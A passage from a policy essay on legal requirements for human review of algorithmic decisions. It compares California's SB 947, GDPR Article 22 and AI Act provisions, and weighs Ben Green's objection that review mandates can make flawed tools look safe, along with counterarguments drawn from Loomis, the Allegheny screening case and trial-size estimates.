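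"Inaccurate" covers factual errors, and "incomplete" can cover individual circumstances. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reports a worker for chronic absence when she is on protected leave. A reviewer who finds a record of the leave in the worker's file must stop the employer from using the report to dismiss her.

However, the statute lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that the software used. If those data contain an error, she may repeat it, as Michigan's investigators could when they used averaged wages. Employees also receive the required notice only when they learn of the decision, so they cannot use it to supply a missing fact beforehand. And the statute does not define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, so employers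 may dispute whether they need a reviewer.

The California law also bars employers from using software to break civil rights laws or to infer an employee's protected status. These bans address bias, but the law doesn't require anyone to compare many decisions, which could reveal it.

| Provision | Factual errors | Individual circumstances | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People can contest a decision | People can explain their situation | Little help without group figures |
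| AI Act, Article 14 | Reviewers can reverse an output | Reviewers can act on a fact if they learn it | Only what a reviewer can recognise |
| AI Act, two-person check | Main purpose | No direct help | Helps if false matches affect one group more |
| AI Act, Article 4a | No direct help | No direct help | Permits the use of sensitive data |
| California, SB 947 | Bars use of inaccurate outputs | Bars use of incomplete outputs | Bans discrimination but requires no audit |

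### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that laws of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms well, which the evidence mostly contradicts. If reviewers can't correct a faulty tool, requiring human review makes the tool look safe without fixing it. Agencies can then adopt software they would otherwise have had to defend, and they and the vendors can blame the reviewer when the software does harm.

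*Loomis* fits this argument well. The court accepted a tool with known weaknesses partly because judges could use their discretion. It also relied on warnings, which did not improve decisions when Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested them. Some evidence also suggests that human involvement makes decisions more acceptable, however good or bad that involvement is. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate as AI became more involved, and they note that a human could make a decision appear more legitimate even if her explanation was inaccurate. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show that agencies adopt worse software because a law requires a reviewer.

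Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. The article in The Parliament Magazine makes a similar proposal for the AI Act, calling for randomised trials of oversight before high-risk systems are approved. It says a system should not go into use in its current form if reviewers can't prevent its biases.

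Defenders of human oversight can reply that it sometimes works. The Allegheny screeners corrected many wrong scores, and Corrêa and colleagues conclude that an extra human safeguard still seems preferable from a regulator's point of view, despite its weaknesses. Green's proposal would allow oversight where evidence supports it, as in Allegheny. But the county learned how useful its screeners were through a glitch that no trial could have included in advance. Reviewers may be worth keeping to catch unexpected failures even if they add nothing in a test of expected ones.

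A court would also need about 7,000 cases in each half of a trial to have a good chance of detecting a fall in mistakes from 25 to 23 percent. That is several times as many as in the published Wisconsin results. While the court waits, people will continue to decide alone, and they make mistakes and discriminate too. If the law requires proof only for the new system, it may keep a worse one in place. Experiments with planted errors would be much quicker, and agencies could at least require them before buying software.

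Crootof and colleagues suggest regulating the whole system of people and software. American rail regulators, for example, require the designers of automatic train controls to consider how much information an operator can process. This makes the designers responsible for giving the operator a manageable job. But Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are expensive and come from industries where failures can kill people, so they may be harder to justify for loan decisions.

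Accuracy may not be the only reason to keep a person involved. A defendant may deserve to have a judge listen to him and explain his sentence, even if she predicts reoffending no better than the software. Green's objection still applies if the court cites her presence as proof that the score is reliable. An agency could avoid this problem by keeping a person to listen and explain, while requiring the software to be acceptable without that person's corrections unless tests have shown that the person makes them.
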